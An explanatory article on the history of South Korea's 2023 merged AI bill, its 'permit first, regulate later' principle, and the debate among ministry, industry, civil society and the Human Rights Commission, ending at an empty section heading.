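# South Korea's failed AI bill of 2023: the National Assembly's science committee and "permit first, regulate later"

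## The committee and the AI bills before it, 2020 to 2021

In February 2023 a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly approved an AI bill that merged seven earlier ones and was based on the principle that developers may release new technology first and the state regulates it afterwards. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill went no further before it expired with the Assembly's term on 29 May 2024. The next Assembly passed the country's first general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024. In *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the Ministry of Science and ICT described the act as support for the AI industry and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI, two aims the 2023 bill had also tried to combine.

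### How a member's bill becomes law

A bill from a member of the Assembly needs at least ten signatures, including the sponsor's, according to *법률안의 국회심의* (2026), a chapter on parliamentary procedure in a handbook by the Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처). Of 459 members' bills on internet regulation in the 21st Assembly (2020 to 2024), 288 had only ten or eleven backers, according to Asia Economy's *'Flying Proposals' Rampant*. The introduction of a bill is therefore weak evidence of broad support.

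The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee responsible for its subject. If the bill proposes a wholly new law, as all the AI bills did, the committee normally has to wait 20 days before taking it up. The sponsor then explains the bill, a staff expert reports on its merits and problems, and the members hold a general debate. New laws also require a public hearing, unless the committee votes to skip it. After the debate the bill goes to a subcommittee, a small group of members who examine it in detail and report back.

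At this stage, the subcommittee can combine several bills that cover the same ground into one text. The full committee can then adopt that text as a "committee alternative", which goes forward in the chair's name. The original bills are then discarded, even if the alternative repeats them almost word for word. In the Ministry's example, the committee combines four bills amending the Road Traffic Act into one alternative and discards all four.

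A majority vote in the full committee sends the bill to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks whether it fits the constitution and other laws and whether its wording is sound. An amendment of September 2021 expressly barred that committee from going beyond those checks. If the judiciary committee delays a bill for 60 days without good reason, the original committee can ask the Speaker to send it to the floor. The bill then goes to a plenary vote, and if it passes, the president promulgates the law within 15 days of receiving it.

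According to the Ministry of Government Legislation, the floor hardly ever objects to what a standing committee has passed, so most bills in effect become law in committee. The full committee's vote therefore matters most. A subcommittee's approval is a recommendation, and until the full committee acts on it, the alternative has no standing of its own and the source bills remain pending. If a committee will not act, three-fifths of its members, or of the whole Assembly, can put a bill on a fast track. The committee then has 180 days, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee another 90, before the bill advances automatically.

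### Lapse, and how to read the totals

Every bill still pending when an Assembly's four-year term ends lapses, even if it has already passed a subcommittee. To take it up again, the next Assembly has to start from introduction, with new sponsors' signatures and new committee review.

*LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025), a study of transport legislation, reports that the 21st Assembly approved 1,359 of the 23,655 bills its members proposed, or under 6 percent. The approved count excludes bills that became law as part of a committee alternative, because the Assembly formally discards them. Bizhankook's *Bills Proposed by 22nd National Assembly Reach All-Time High* uses the same total but counts 7,220 bills, or 30.5 percent, as passed or otherwise reflected in law. If the two counts are compatible, nearly 5,900 members' bills became law as part of another bill, more than four times as many as passed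 under their own names. For example, Asia Economy found that of 14 internet bills that completed the process in one batch, the Assembly had approved one and discarded 13 in favor of alternatives.

Most bills lapsed by any of these counts, even with bills from the government and committees added. Asia Economy's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%* puts the full total at 25,857 bills, of which the Assembly disposed of 9,479, including the 2,963 it passed. That leaves 16,378, the number that lapsed according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over Repeated Political Conflicts in Female-Minority National Assembly*.

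| What the count covers | Proposed | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' bills approved under their own names | 23,655 | 1,359 | 5.7% |
| Members' bills approved or reflected in another law | 23,655 | 7,220 | 30.5% |
| All bills, including those from government and committees, passed | 25,857 | 2,963 | 11.4% |

The AI bills were among the 16,378 that expired at the end of the term. *Is South Korea interested in artificial intelligence at the national level?*, a blog editorial from just after the term ended, lists twelve of them, each with its result given as expiration of the term of office. Because the full committee never adopted the merged text, it never discarded the bills that had gone into it, and they expired as separate bills.

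### A committee with more than AI on its agenda

AI bills go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, or Science and ICT Committee for short. It oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT, the broadcasting and communications regulator, and the nuclear safety commission. *Policy and Law Report Vol.112* (2021), a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종), lists one AI bill alongside four telecoms bills that members had put before the committee within about a week in November 2021. Two of the telecoms bills dealt with what content companies such as Netflix should pay for using Korean networks, one with illegal material online, and one with the users of platforms that shut down.

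Unlike network fees, which are a commercial question, broadcasting is a party-political one. When disputes over broadcasting stop the committee from meeting, its work on AI stops too, which became a real problem for the merged bill in its last year.

### What the government preferred

The 20th Assembly had already failed to pass AI legislation. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, lists six bills from February 2017 to November 2019, on subjects from robotics to the "fourth industrial revolution". All six lapsed in May 2020. The bills leaned heavily towards promoting technology, as government policy did at the time. Officials worried that early regulation would stifle innovation, and the public knew AI mainly from the March 2016 Go match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4 to 1. The defeat shocked people but, on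 balance, left them fascinated with the technology.

The government's December 2019 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence had three parts: building an AI ecosystem, making greater use of AI, and making AI "human-centered". It called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms but did not say what the standards should contain. An expert group worked out the contents over the following year, and on 23 December 2020 the ministries jointly issued ethics standards with three basic principles and ten key requirements covering the whole process of developing and using AI.

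These standards were not binding. Park and colleagues find the principles fairly similar to those other governments and companies had published, but think the document stood out for how openly it put industry first. Its stated aim was "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors", without constraining research or burdening companies seeking legitimate profit. They describe this as a promote-first, regulate-later approach, and it predates the 2023 bill by more than two years.

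### The Lee Luda affair

In the same month as the ethics standards, the company ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female college student. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users in under a month. ScatterLab had trained its language model on real people's conversations, and the chatbot replied with whole sentences picked from a database of messages written by women in their twenties. Users soon found that it made discriminatory remarks, including about gender, and disclosed personal data. ScatterLab suspended the service and then scrapped the model.

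The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed fines and corrective measures in April. It found that ScatterLab had taken the conversations from its other services without proper consent. Korean law lets companies process pseudonymized data without consent for scientific research, but the commission held that the exemption did not apply because ScatterLab had not done enough to pseudonymize the dialogues, and because sending people's actual sentences out through a chatbot was not scientific research.

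According to Park and colleagues, this was the first time Korean authorities had treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. The findings the paper reports all concern data, and none addresses the discriminatory remarks, which were a large part of the outcry. A chatbot trained on properly obtained conversations could have made the same remarks, so the case does not show that existing law was sufficient.

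Pressure for legislation grew. In a joint declaration in May 2021, 120 civic groups called on the government and the Assembly for AI laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. The government also acted, but within its existing approach. On 13 May 2021, the ministries jointly issued *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* ("Strategy for Realizing Trustworthy AI"; 관계부처 합동, 2021). It cites Lee Luda and a deepfake of Barack Obama among the unexpected social problems behind it. Its measures for putting the ethics standards into practice were education, a self-assessment checklist for developers and users, and a public forum.

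### The bills of 2020 and 2021

Members of the 21st Assembly introduced nine AI-related bills between July 2020 and November 2021, more than in the entire previous term. Six of them later went into the merged bill. Park So-young (박소영, 2023) names their sponsors in *인공지능의 FATE(공정성·책임성·투명성·윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점*, a brief for the National Assembly Research Service. The three left out concerned AI industrial complexes, AI education and the fourth industrial revolution.

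| Date | Sponsor | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | AI research, industry promotion and ethical responsibility |
| 3 September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Promotion of the AI industry |
| 29 October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | A basic law for AI technology |
| 1 July 2021 | Jung Pil-mo | Promotion of AI and a foundation for trust in it |
| 19 July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | A general AI law, mostly promotion |
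| 24 November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Binding rules for algorithms and high-risk AI, with some promotion |

Yang's bill was fairly typical of the 2020 group. As Yoon Jamin reported in *Assemblywoman Yang Hyang-ja Proposes the "Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry"*, it offered companies tax reductions and technical support, provided for specialized AI complexes, and set up a promotion committee under the prime minister. It also included a duty to protect human rights. Yang argued for the bill on economic grounds, citing a 2018 survey of 200 Korean companies in which only 12.5 percent said they used AI. She also had a local interest in it, since she represented a district in Gwangju, where an AI complex worth about 400 billion won was due to be built by 2024.

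From July 2021, the word "trust" began to appear in the bills' titles, and foreign industry began to pay attention. BSA, which represents the global software industry, commented on Jung's bill in *Act on Creating Foundation for Trust and Fostering Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it sent to Jung's office and the committee within about a month.

### Two bills, four months apart

The last two bills in the table, the Act on Artificial Intelligence and the Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, would have done very different things despite their similar names. Both came after Lee Luda and had the stated aim of combining growth with protection.

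Lee Yong-bin introduced the first bill with 30 co-sponsors. Much of it was industrial policy. 법무법인 세종's *Policy and Law Report Vol.95* (2021), another Shin & Kim newsletter, lists a basic plan for AI every three years, a national promotion center, and state support for research, standards, data, specialized AI companies, regional clusters and test facilities. By Park and colleagues' count, the chapters on development and use made up nearly three-quarters of the text.

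Article 32, near the end of the bill, required developers to "endeavor" to make their AI trustworthy. The bill attached no penalty to its governance provisions, so it is hard to see what a developer could have done to break them. The ministry would draw up policies to minimize risks and support voluntary certification. It would also have to protect information about the structure and algorithms of developers' technology, which protected companies rather than the people affected by their systems.

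Yoon Young-chan's bill, introduced with 11 co-sponsors, still promoted AI through state-backed research and funding to bring results to market. But it also placed specific legal obligations on developers and operators (Article 6). Users of high-risk AI could themselves demand an explanation, object, or refuse the technology (Article 19), and could claim damages from the operator for harm (Article 20). A committee under the prime minister would set policy on high-risk AI, and a separate body would mediate disputes.

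Everything then depended on what counted as high-risk. The bill defined it as AI with a significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights, in seven categories:

1. AI related to human life
2. biometric identification
3. the running of major infrastructure, such as transport, water, gas, heating and electricity
4. decisions on hiring, staff evaluation or job placement
5. essential public and private services, such as emergency services and loan ratings
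6. the use of state powers that could violate fundamental rights, such as investigation and prosecution
7. immigration, asylum and border control, such as checking documents and assessing risk

Park and colleagues compare this design to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Most of the categories name a recognizable use, so a company selling recruitment software would know it was covered. The first category, "related to human life", is much looser. It could mean a surgical robot or almost anything used in a hospital or a car, and a company would have had to wait for the government or a court to find out.

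The Lee Luda affair may explain less about Yoon's stricter bill than the dates suggest. Park and colleagues link the affair to the demand for tougher legislation, but Lee Yong-bin's much softer bill came out of the same climate. Shin & Kim's summary of the reasons given for Yoon's bill does not mention the chatbot. The reasons it lists are that people use services without knowing that an algorithm is involved, and that such services may discriminate against users or restrict their rights. Both bills went into the 2023 merger, together with one that Yoon Doo-hyun introduced in December 2022, which kept the high-risk label but reduced the operator's duties to giving notice.

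## What the subcommittee approved in February 2023

In September 2022 the government announced that it would propose a framework act on AI, as part of a digital strategy built around private-sector initiative. Park and colleagues note that the constitution lets the government introduce its own bills. The main bill, however, came from a member of the National Assembly. On 7 December 2022 Yoon Doo-hyun, of the governing People Power Party, introduced bill no. 2118726, on fostering the AI industry and securing trust in it.

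On 13 February 2023, BSA (2023) sent the Science and ICT Committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT comments on his bill, which it understood would be the basis of a merged bill that both were considering. The ICT subcommittee approved the merged bill the next day.

The approved bill merged seven bills: Yoon Doo-hyun's and six introduced in 2020 and 2021, from Lee Sang-min's to Yoon Young-chan's. The sponsors of the six earlier bills all belonged to the Democratic Party when they introduced them, so the merger crossed party lines.

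The full committee never approved the merged text. The seven source bills were still pending in May 2024, and the committee would have discarded them if it had adopted the merged text. Digital Policy Alert's *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation, wrongly says the bill passed the full committee on 14 February.

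### Reconstructing an unpublished text

Park and colleagues, whose article was accepted in April 2024, fourteen months after the vote, state in a footnote that the text of the merged bill was still not public. This may be because a subcommittee draft has no bill number of its own, and therefore no page in the Assembly's bill database.

Later accounts tend not to distinguish the merged bill from Yoon Doo-hyun's. Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, refers to an AI basic law introduced in 2022 and since discarded. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* traces even the AI Basic Act to December 2022.

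A June 2023 survey of pending AI bills by the law firm Shin & Kim (2023), *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*, is helpful because it probably describes the merged text, though under the number and date of Yoon's bill. The title it gives, on fostering the industry and creating a "foundation for trust", matches the one Digital Policy Alert gives the merged bill, while BSA's title for Yoon's bill has "securing trust". The survey also mentions a duty to take measures to ensure trustworthiness, which is missing from both BSA's and Park and colleagues' accounts of Yoon's bill.

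BSA's letter also hints at a newer draft, which BSA had probably seen or heard about. BSA asks for clear wording if the final law includes an article on the responsibilities of "AI-related businesses", such as making their systems reliable and safe. It puts that phrase in quotation marks, but the definitions it reproduces from Yoon's bill use a different term, "AI business operator".

The evidence for each provision is uneven:

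| Provision | Evidence from Yoon Doo-hyun's bill | Evidence on the merged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Article 2, in BSA | None |
| Basic plan and AI committee | None | Digital Policy Alert |
| Industry support | Articles 15 and 25, in BSA | Digital Policy Alert, Shin & Kim |
| Ethics principles | None | Digital Policy Alert |
| High-risk areas | Article 2, in BSA | Digital Policy Alert, criteria only |
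| Notice to users | Article 27, in BSA | Shin & Kim, probably |
| Trust and safety measures | None | Shin & Kim, probably |
| Permit first, regulate later | Park and colleagues | Park and colleagues, Digital Policy Alert |
| Penalties | None | None |

### Definition, planning and support

Yoon's bill defined AI as the use of electronic means to reproduce what the human mind can do, for example learn, reason, perceive, judge and understand language. This is broad enough to include a program that imitates judgment by scoring loan applications with fixed, hand-written rules, or translation software from long before neural networks that imitated an understanding of language.

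BSA asked the Assembly to adopt the OECD's definition instead, which covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. It argued mainly that other governments already used that definition, so companies could follow one standard across borders. The change may not have narrowed the law much, since the loan program makes recommendations too.

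The merged bill provided for a basic AI plan, a committee to guide AI development, and a set of ethical principles, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its entry on the bill does not describe the committee's powers or mention any duty attached to the principles. South Korea had already had non-binding ethics standards since December 2020, so putting principles into a statute would have changed little for companies unless breaking them had consequences.

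Shin & Kim classes the bill as a law to promote industry. Yoon's version let the science minister support projects to verify and certify the reliability of AI (Article 25), and told the minister to work with international standards bodies (Article 15). BSA liked the work on international standards more than certification. It worried that certification would be too rigid for risks that depend on where a system is used, and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. It also warned against a Korea-specific standard, noting that the International Organization for Standardization's AI committee had finished ten sets of standards and was developing 27 more.

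### What counted as high-risk

Article 2 of Yoon's bill listed these areas:

- the supply of energy and drinking water
- healthcare
- medical devices
- the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis and use of biometric information
- evaluations with a significant impact on individual rights and obligations, such as recruitment and loan review
- other uses that a presidential decree might add because of their impact on safety, health or fundamental rights

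To be high-risk, an AI on the list also had to be likely to have a significant impact on the protection of life, physical safety and fundamental rights. BSA read the bill as requiring both conditions and approved of this, because otherwise an energy company's payroll software would be high-risk merely for belonging to an energy company. It wanted an even stricter threshold, a "direct, substantial risk of harm".

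This list dropped two categories from Yoon Young-chan's 2021 list that concern the state's power over individuals: investigation and prosecution, and immigration control. A police face-recognition system might still have counted as biometric analysis, but software that ranked suspects from case files would have been covered only if it counted as an "evaluation" or the government added it by decree. The decree clause let the government extend the list without going back to the Assembly, but did not require it to.

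It is unclear whether the merged bill kept the same list. Digital Policy Alert mentions only criteria "including direct human connection and safety", and "direct human connection" is too vague to show whether the list still included recruitment, for example.

Under Article 26 of Yoon's bill, a company unsure whether its AI was high-risk could ask the science minister to confirm. The minister had to answer and could set up an expert committee to advise. Asking was optional, so a company could also make its own judgment and go ahead.

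### Notice, safety measures and penalties

Under Article 27 of Yoon's bill, anyone intending to provide a product or service using high-risk AI had to tell users in advance that it used such AI. A notice on the provider's website or in the product manual was enough. According to Park and colleagues, this was the only duty Yoon's bill placed on high-risk operators. The bill left building the infrastructure for trustworthy AI to the government.

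It was unclear who had to give the notice under Article 27. BSA wanted the duty to fall on the business that deploys an AI system, since the developer often does not know how customers will use it. But its letter is inconsistent about what the article already required. In one passage BSA objects that developers would find the duty difficult or impossible to meet, and in another it reads the article as excluding them. If an industry body with lawyers could read the article both ways, small companies would have struggled to interpret it too.

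The merged bill probably went further than Yoon's by adding a duty to take measures to ensure trustworthiness, which appears in Shin & Kim's survey. This could have been the most demanding part of the bill if it required, for example, testing a model for bias before every release, or a formality if an internal policy document was enough. The survey does not specify the measures, and neither did BSA's suggested wording for such an article.

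None of these accounts mentions a fine or any other penalty for ignoring the high-risk duties. This is weak evidence that the bill had none, since short summaries leave things out. But it is consistent with Park and colleagues' listing of the National Human Rights Commission among critics of AI proposals that lacked necessary sanctions. They also describe an AI accountability bill, introduced two weeks after the subcommittee's vote, with stricter duties for high-risk operators and civil penalties for violations.

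### "Permit first, regulate later"

The bill's central principle was *useon heoyong, sahu gyuje*. In Shin & Kim's paraphrase, the state would first permit AI research and the release of AI services, and regulate only where problems arose. Digital Policy Alert describes it as allowing AI development without government pre-approval. The merged bill carried the principle over from Yoon's bill, where Park and colleagues translate it as "preferential permission and ex-post regulation."

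Park and colleagues trace the wording directly to Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, a general law on how the state makes rules. Under Article 5-2, national and local authorities writing rules for products and services based on new technology must first consider certain approaches, such as listing what is restricted and allowing everything else, or imposing duties after release instead of before it. They can still choose another approach. The AI bill turned this general instruction to rule-makers into a basic principle of AI law, which Park and colleagues interpret as a willingness to accept some risk.

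The permit-first clause is a presumption against prior restriction, not an exemption from existing law. A company can release a product without a license, and a ministry that wants to require one has to justify it. From the first day, the company still has to obey every statute already in force. Korea grants exemptions separately, through a regulatory sandbox in which the authorities can lift particular rules for a particular product for a limited time. None of the accounts of the merged bill describes the permit-first clause as suspending any statute.

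Another bill from 2023 supports the narrower reading. It would have banned some kinds of AI outright, with criminal penalties for developing or using them, and it also referred to "permit first, regulate later." Park and colleagues find the combination incongruous, and as policy it probably is, but the bill's sponsors evidently did not think the principle overrode its bans.

The presumption could still have had an effect where existing law did not apply. A ministry that wanted to restrict a new kind of AI product before release would have had to argue against a statutory principle, and by the time it had evidence of a problem, people could already have been harmed.

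Shin & Kim presents the two duties for high-risk AI, notice and trust measures, as the qualification to the principle. Its summary does not specify how serious a problem had to be before the state could step in, or whether the clause had its own exception for threats to life, safety or rights. Article 2 of Yoon's bill does refer to life, safety and rights, but to help determine which AI is high-risk.

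### A company that sells hiring software

Suppose the merged bill had kept the details of Yoon's bill and become law, and a company wanted to sell employers software that ranks job applicants.

The company would have needed no approval before launch. It would first have had to work out whether its software was high-risk. The ranking tool fairly clearly was, because recruitment is on the list and a ranking that decides who gets an interview plausibly has a significant impact on fundamental rights. A tool that only scheduled the interviews would probably have failed the second condition. The company could have asked the minister to confirm either answer. For the ranking tool, it would then have had to notify users and take whatever trust measures the law required.

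But the "user" in Yoon's bill was the person who receives the AI product or service. For hiring software, that is most naturally the employer who buys it. The software company could have put a notice in the manual, and the applicants ranked by the software might never have seen it. Shin & Kim reports that from late March 2023, members introduced three bills to amend the law on fair hiring procedures and require employers to tell applicants in advance about any use of AI. Those bills would have been less necessary if the merged bill had clearly protected applicants.

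Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the software marks women down. None of the accounts of the merged bill mentions a right to an explanation, a right to object, or a claim for damages. Yoon Young-chan's bill had offered all three to users of high-risk AI, although the word "user" could have caused problems there too. Under the merged bill, the complaint might have persuaded the government to regulate hiring software more strictly in future, but it would have done little for the applicant.

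She would have had to rely on existing law, which the permit-first clause left in place. The equal employment act already barred employers from discriminating by sex in recruitment, whether a manager or a program did the ranking, but she would have struggled to prove discrimination without access to the software. Yang (2023), in *생성형 AI의 개발 및 이용에 관한 규제의 필요성*, lists other statutes that governed AI at the time, including the privacy and copyright acts and several on telecoms and information networks. The most relevant here is the privacy act. If the company had trained its model on old applications without proper consent, the privacy regulator could have acted against it for misusing data, as it had against ScatterLab, but not for ranking women lower.

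The privacy act has since gained a provision closer to her complaint, Article 37-2. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang Seung-yeop, 2025) describes it as giving people rights of consent and information with regard to AI. The provision took effect only in March 2024, too late to help anyone rejected by hiring software in 2023.

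## The dispute over "permit first, regulate later"

Under the merged bill, a job applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have had to wait for the government to notice the problem and write a rule. The Ministry of Science and ICT and much of Korean industry defended this approach. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission wanted companies to have enforceable duties from the start. Some in industry also criticized the bill, because they thought it regulated too much.

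### The case for permitting first

The ministry argued that Korea was only beginning to adopt AI and should keep regulation to a minimum. This summary comes from the ministry's opponents, in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion on the next Assembly's AI bills. The groups behind it were the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital rights group Jinbonet, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. But Park and colleagues, who are academics, describe official thinking in much the same way. They report fears that regulation would stifle innovation and that the state might accidentally pick winners. In international talks, Korea also questioned whether governments should impose strict duties to prevent risks that some considered ill-defined.

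Industry's argument was more about competition. In an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Jinbonet's president, Byoung-il Oh, writes that companies, sympathetic experts and conservative media argued that the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that Korea had no reason to hurry. Oh disagrees with them, but the argument has some merit. Large Korean technology companies such as Naver and Kakao were building very large AI models, and strict rules would have applied to them as well as to American companies.

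From 2013 to 2023, South Korea attracted $7 billion in private AI investment, far behind the United States with $335 billion and China with $104 billion, according to figures cited in Sangchul Park's *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2024). But Germany and France each attracted more than South Korea, and the EU's AI Act took effect only in August 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of whether strict rules drive investment away. Park and colleagues call the effect of regulation on innovation "hotly debated", since rules can raise costs but can also make people more willing to trust a product.

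Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as an example of early regulation. The act required at least three people to accompany a vehicle, one of them walking ahead with a red flag, and set a speed limit of 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns. Legislators later replaced this kind of rule with safety standards, insurance and liability for accidents. The example supports waiting until the risks are better understood, but it gives less support to the merged bill, because insurance and liability compensate people who are hurt, and none of the accounts of the bill mentions anything similar.

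### What the civil society groups wanted

The groups' position predated the merged bill. In their declaration of 24 May 2021, the 120 organizations asked for an AI law with four elements, which Oh lists in his article. The table compares these elements with the merged bill and with the four groups' more detailed requests of October 2024.

| Demand in 2021 | Merged bill | Requests in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
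| National supervision of AI | A committee to guide AI development | An authority independent of the science ministry |
| Transparency and participation | Notice to users of high-risk AI, probably | Notice or explanation for everyone affected |
| Risk assessment and control | Trust measures, probably | Banned uses, impact assessments, record-keeping |
| Redress | None known | Rights to object and to complain to an authority |

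After the subcommittee's vote on 14 February 2023, the groups asked the full committee not to take up the bill. They objected first to the procedure. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee et al., 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, says the subcommittee passed the bill "suddenly", without enough public hearings, and that the minutes show no substantial debate on the main issues. Both organizations campaigned against the bill, so their account is partisan, but the complaint is plausible because the merged text was still unpublished more than a year later.

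The groups sent the committee a written opinion. The ministry replied on 26 April 2023, and the groups then submitted a rebuttal. Chang and colleagues argue that the ministry effectively controlled the bill's content. The ministry's reply to an opinion sent to legislators fits that view, though ministries normally comment on bills in their field.

The groups objected to the ministry as supervisor partly because a ministry whose job is to help the AI industry grow has a reason to regulate it leniently. The 2024 opinion also says the ministry had shown little expertise or interest in safety and human rights. The groups argue that a committee above the ministry would not solve this, because the ministry would still do most of the work.

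The 2024 opinion proposes different duties for developers and for businesses that use AI. Developers would keep technical documents and logs, assess whether their training data was suitable, secure their systems, and give customers adequate information. A business using the system would follow the developer's instructions, monitor the results, report accidents, and inform the people affected. For instance, a hospital that buys diagnostic software could not check how the developer had trained it, but could notice if it kept missing tumors.

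The groups also wanted rights for people who never use an AI system themselves and so would not be reached by a notice to "users". Their examples include someone whose welfare claim an agency assesses with AI, and a suspect profiled by the police, who may never find out that AI was involved.

### Were the harms real yet?

Waiting to regulate would have done little harm if AI had not yet hurt many people. Park So-young's July 2023 brief for the National Assembly Research Service cites a public database in which reported AI incidents and controversies rose from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. Some of this increase must reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage, so it does not show that the technology became 26 times more dangerous.

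Oh writes that South Korean public bodies had adopted AI recruitment systems without properly checking their performance or risks, and that two ministries gave a private company facial recognition data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without consent, for an airport immigration project. In February 2023, the month of the subcommittee's vote, the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Kakao for manipulating its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favor its own taxis.

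Supporters of the bill could have cited the Kakao case too, because a regulator found the problem and punished the company without an AI law. In its research on Korean AI cases, published by APC, Jinbonet acknowledges that the competition and privacy regulators had imposed sanctions in some of them. But each regulator could act only within its own field, and no equivalent body was responsible for checking whether a recruitment system worked.

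The 2024 opinion adds two cases from late 2023. In one, an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed him to death. In the other, a bank dismissed 240 call-center workers after introducing an AI service. The robot case supports the groups' demands for safety duties and accident reports. The dismissals are a weaker example, since none of the duties the groups proposed would have stopped a bank from replacing staff with software that worked.

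In May 2024, the day before the AI summit in Seoul, Minbyun's digital committee and its allies wrote in a joint statement that the excitement after ChatGPT's release was subsiding and that international agreement about AI's risks was growing.

### The groups' own bill

In 2023 Jinbonet and other digital rights groups drafted an alternative bill, which they planned to submit to the Assembly. They presented it to activists and experts on 22 November at a civil society forum funded by APC. According to Chang and colleagues, the bill was meant to prevent harm from AI and set up procedures for redress.

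The groups' draft made it harder to dismiss them as opponents of any AI law. Oh writes that they agreed Korea needed one, and that they had studied the European debate while recognizing that Korea's legal system and social conditions were different. But no member introduced the draft in the 21st Assembly. The groups submitted it as a petition in December 2024, through a member of the 22nd Assembly.

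### The Human Rights Commission's opinion

The National Human Rights Commission had been asking for human rights provisions in AI bills since before the Lee Luda affair. In 2020 it commented on an AI promotion bill from the previous Assembly, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. It warned of discrimination and surveillance, and said the Assembly should write protections into such laws. According to Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, the commission's own guidelines, issued in May 2022, covered transparency, discrimination and human rights impact assessments, among other things.

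The commission probably adopted its opinion on the 2023 bill in July and delivered it to the Speaker in August. Park and colleagues date the decision to July, while Chang and colleagues date the recommendation to the Speaker to 21 August. The commission's first recommendation was to delete the permit-first principle. Park and colleagues cite it among critics who thought the bill was inconsistent because it aimed to prevent AI risks but preferred to regulate them afterwards.

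The commission also wanted the bill to prevent and regulate human rights violations and discrimination, including through human rights impact assessments. In such an assessment, an organization identifies whom a system could harm, and how, before the harm happens. The 2024 opinion cites the commission in support of requiring these assessments, at least for businesses that use high-risk AI. According to the opinion, the commission had also called for a clear statement of the rights of users and data subjects, with a procedure for redress.

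An assessment duty would have been hard to apply at first. The commission did not publish its own assessment tool until May 2024, so a company trying to comply in 2023 would have had little guidance. The Assembly could have dealt with this by delaying when the duty took effect.

The commission's support was valuable to the groups because the commission is a state body, but that support was not fully independent of their campaign. Oh writes that Jinbonet activists took part in the research for both the 2022 guidelines and the assessment tool. The commission's agreement with Jinbonet is therefore weaker evidence than if the two had reached the same view separately.

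Chang and colleagues say that the Assembly "completely ignored" the opinion. That seems too strong for the permit-first clause, which the ministry later dropped, though Chang and colleagues credit this to pressure from civil society. It is a fair description for the impact assessment. The commission could only make recommendations, and it was still making them in September 2025. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that it asked the Assembly that month to be careful about a proposal to suspend some of the duties the AI Basic Act places on companies.

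### The opposite criticism

BSA's main objection to Yoon Doo-hyun's bill was that binding legislation "may be premature" while the technology and other countries' policies were changing so quickly. It suggested comprehensive voluntary guidelines instead. BSA's members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Oracle, but not Naver or Kakao, so its letter reflects the views of global software companies more than those of the Korean industry the bill was meant to foster.

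If the Assembly did legislate, BSA wanted it to separate developers from deployers, the businesses that use an AI system. Yoon's bill covered both with the term "AI business operator", meaning anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry. BSA argued that responsibility should depend on whether the deployer used the system as intended and how far the deployer had modified it. If an employer bought software meant for scheduling interviews and used it to reject applicants, the developer would have a good case that it was not responsible.

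BSA and the civil society groups agreed on many points. Both wanted the OECD's definition of AI, separate duties for developers and deployers, and a clearer definition of "user". Both also preferred the term "high-risk AI" to "AI used in high-risk areas", because a harmless program can be used in a dangerous industry. Both recommended impact assessments, but they disagreed over whether the state should require them and punish companies that ignored their duties. The Assembly could have fixed much of the drafting without settling that disagreement.

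Sangchul Park argues instead against "horizontal" laws like the EU's AI Act, which apply one package of rules to all high-risk systems on the assumption that AI systems have common causes of harm, such as opacity and unpredictability. In his view, a self-driving car and a credit-scoring program do not need the same rules, because the car mainly raises questions of safety and the program questions of fairness. He counts South Korea among the countries that modeled their AI bills on the EU's.

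He would instead sort AI by what it does. Autonomous systems would have to be safe. Systems that allocate jobs or loans would have to be fair and explainable, and those used for punishment would have to be accurate and explainable. Systems that recognize people or things would have to be accurate and robust and protect privacy, while rules for generative AI would deal with misuse and infringement. Regulators would use international technical standards to measure each of these.

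This is a stronger argument against the EU's law than against the merged bill. The bill borrowed the idea of a high-risk list, but none of the accounts of it mentions banned uses or compulsory assessment of high-risk systems before sale, both of which are in the EU's law. The argument also does not necessarily support permitting first. Park's scheme would require hiring software to be fair and explainable, which is a stricter requirement than a notice in a manual.

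Ko Haksoo, the head of the privacy regulator, also took a middle position. According to Shin & Kim, he proposed at a conference on 23 June 2023 to replace detailed rules with principles and to grade regulation by risk. He wanted safeguards for companies that provide AI services, but said the companies should do their best, before and after the fact, to keep AI from unfairly infringing people's rights over their data.

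### Did the bill put any duties on companies?

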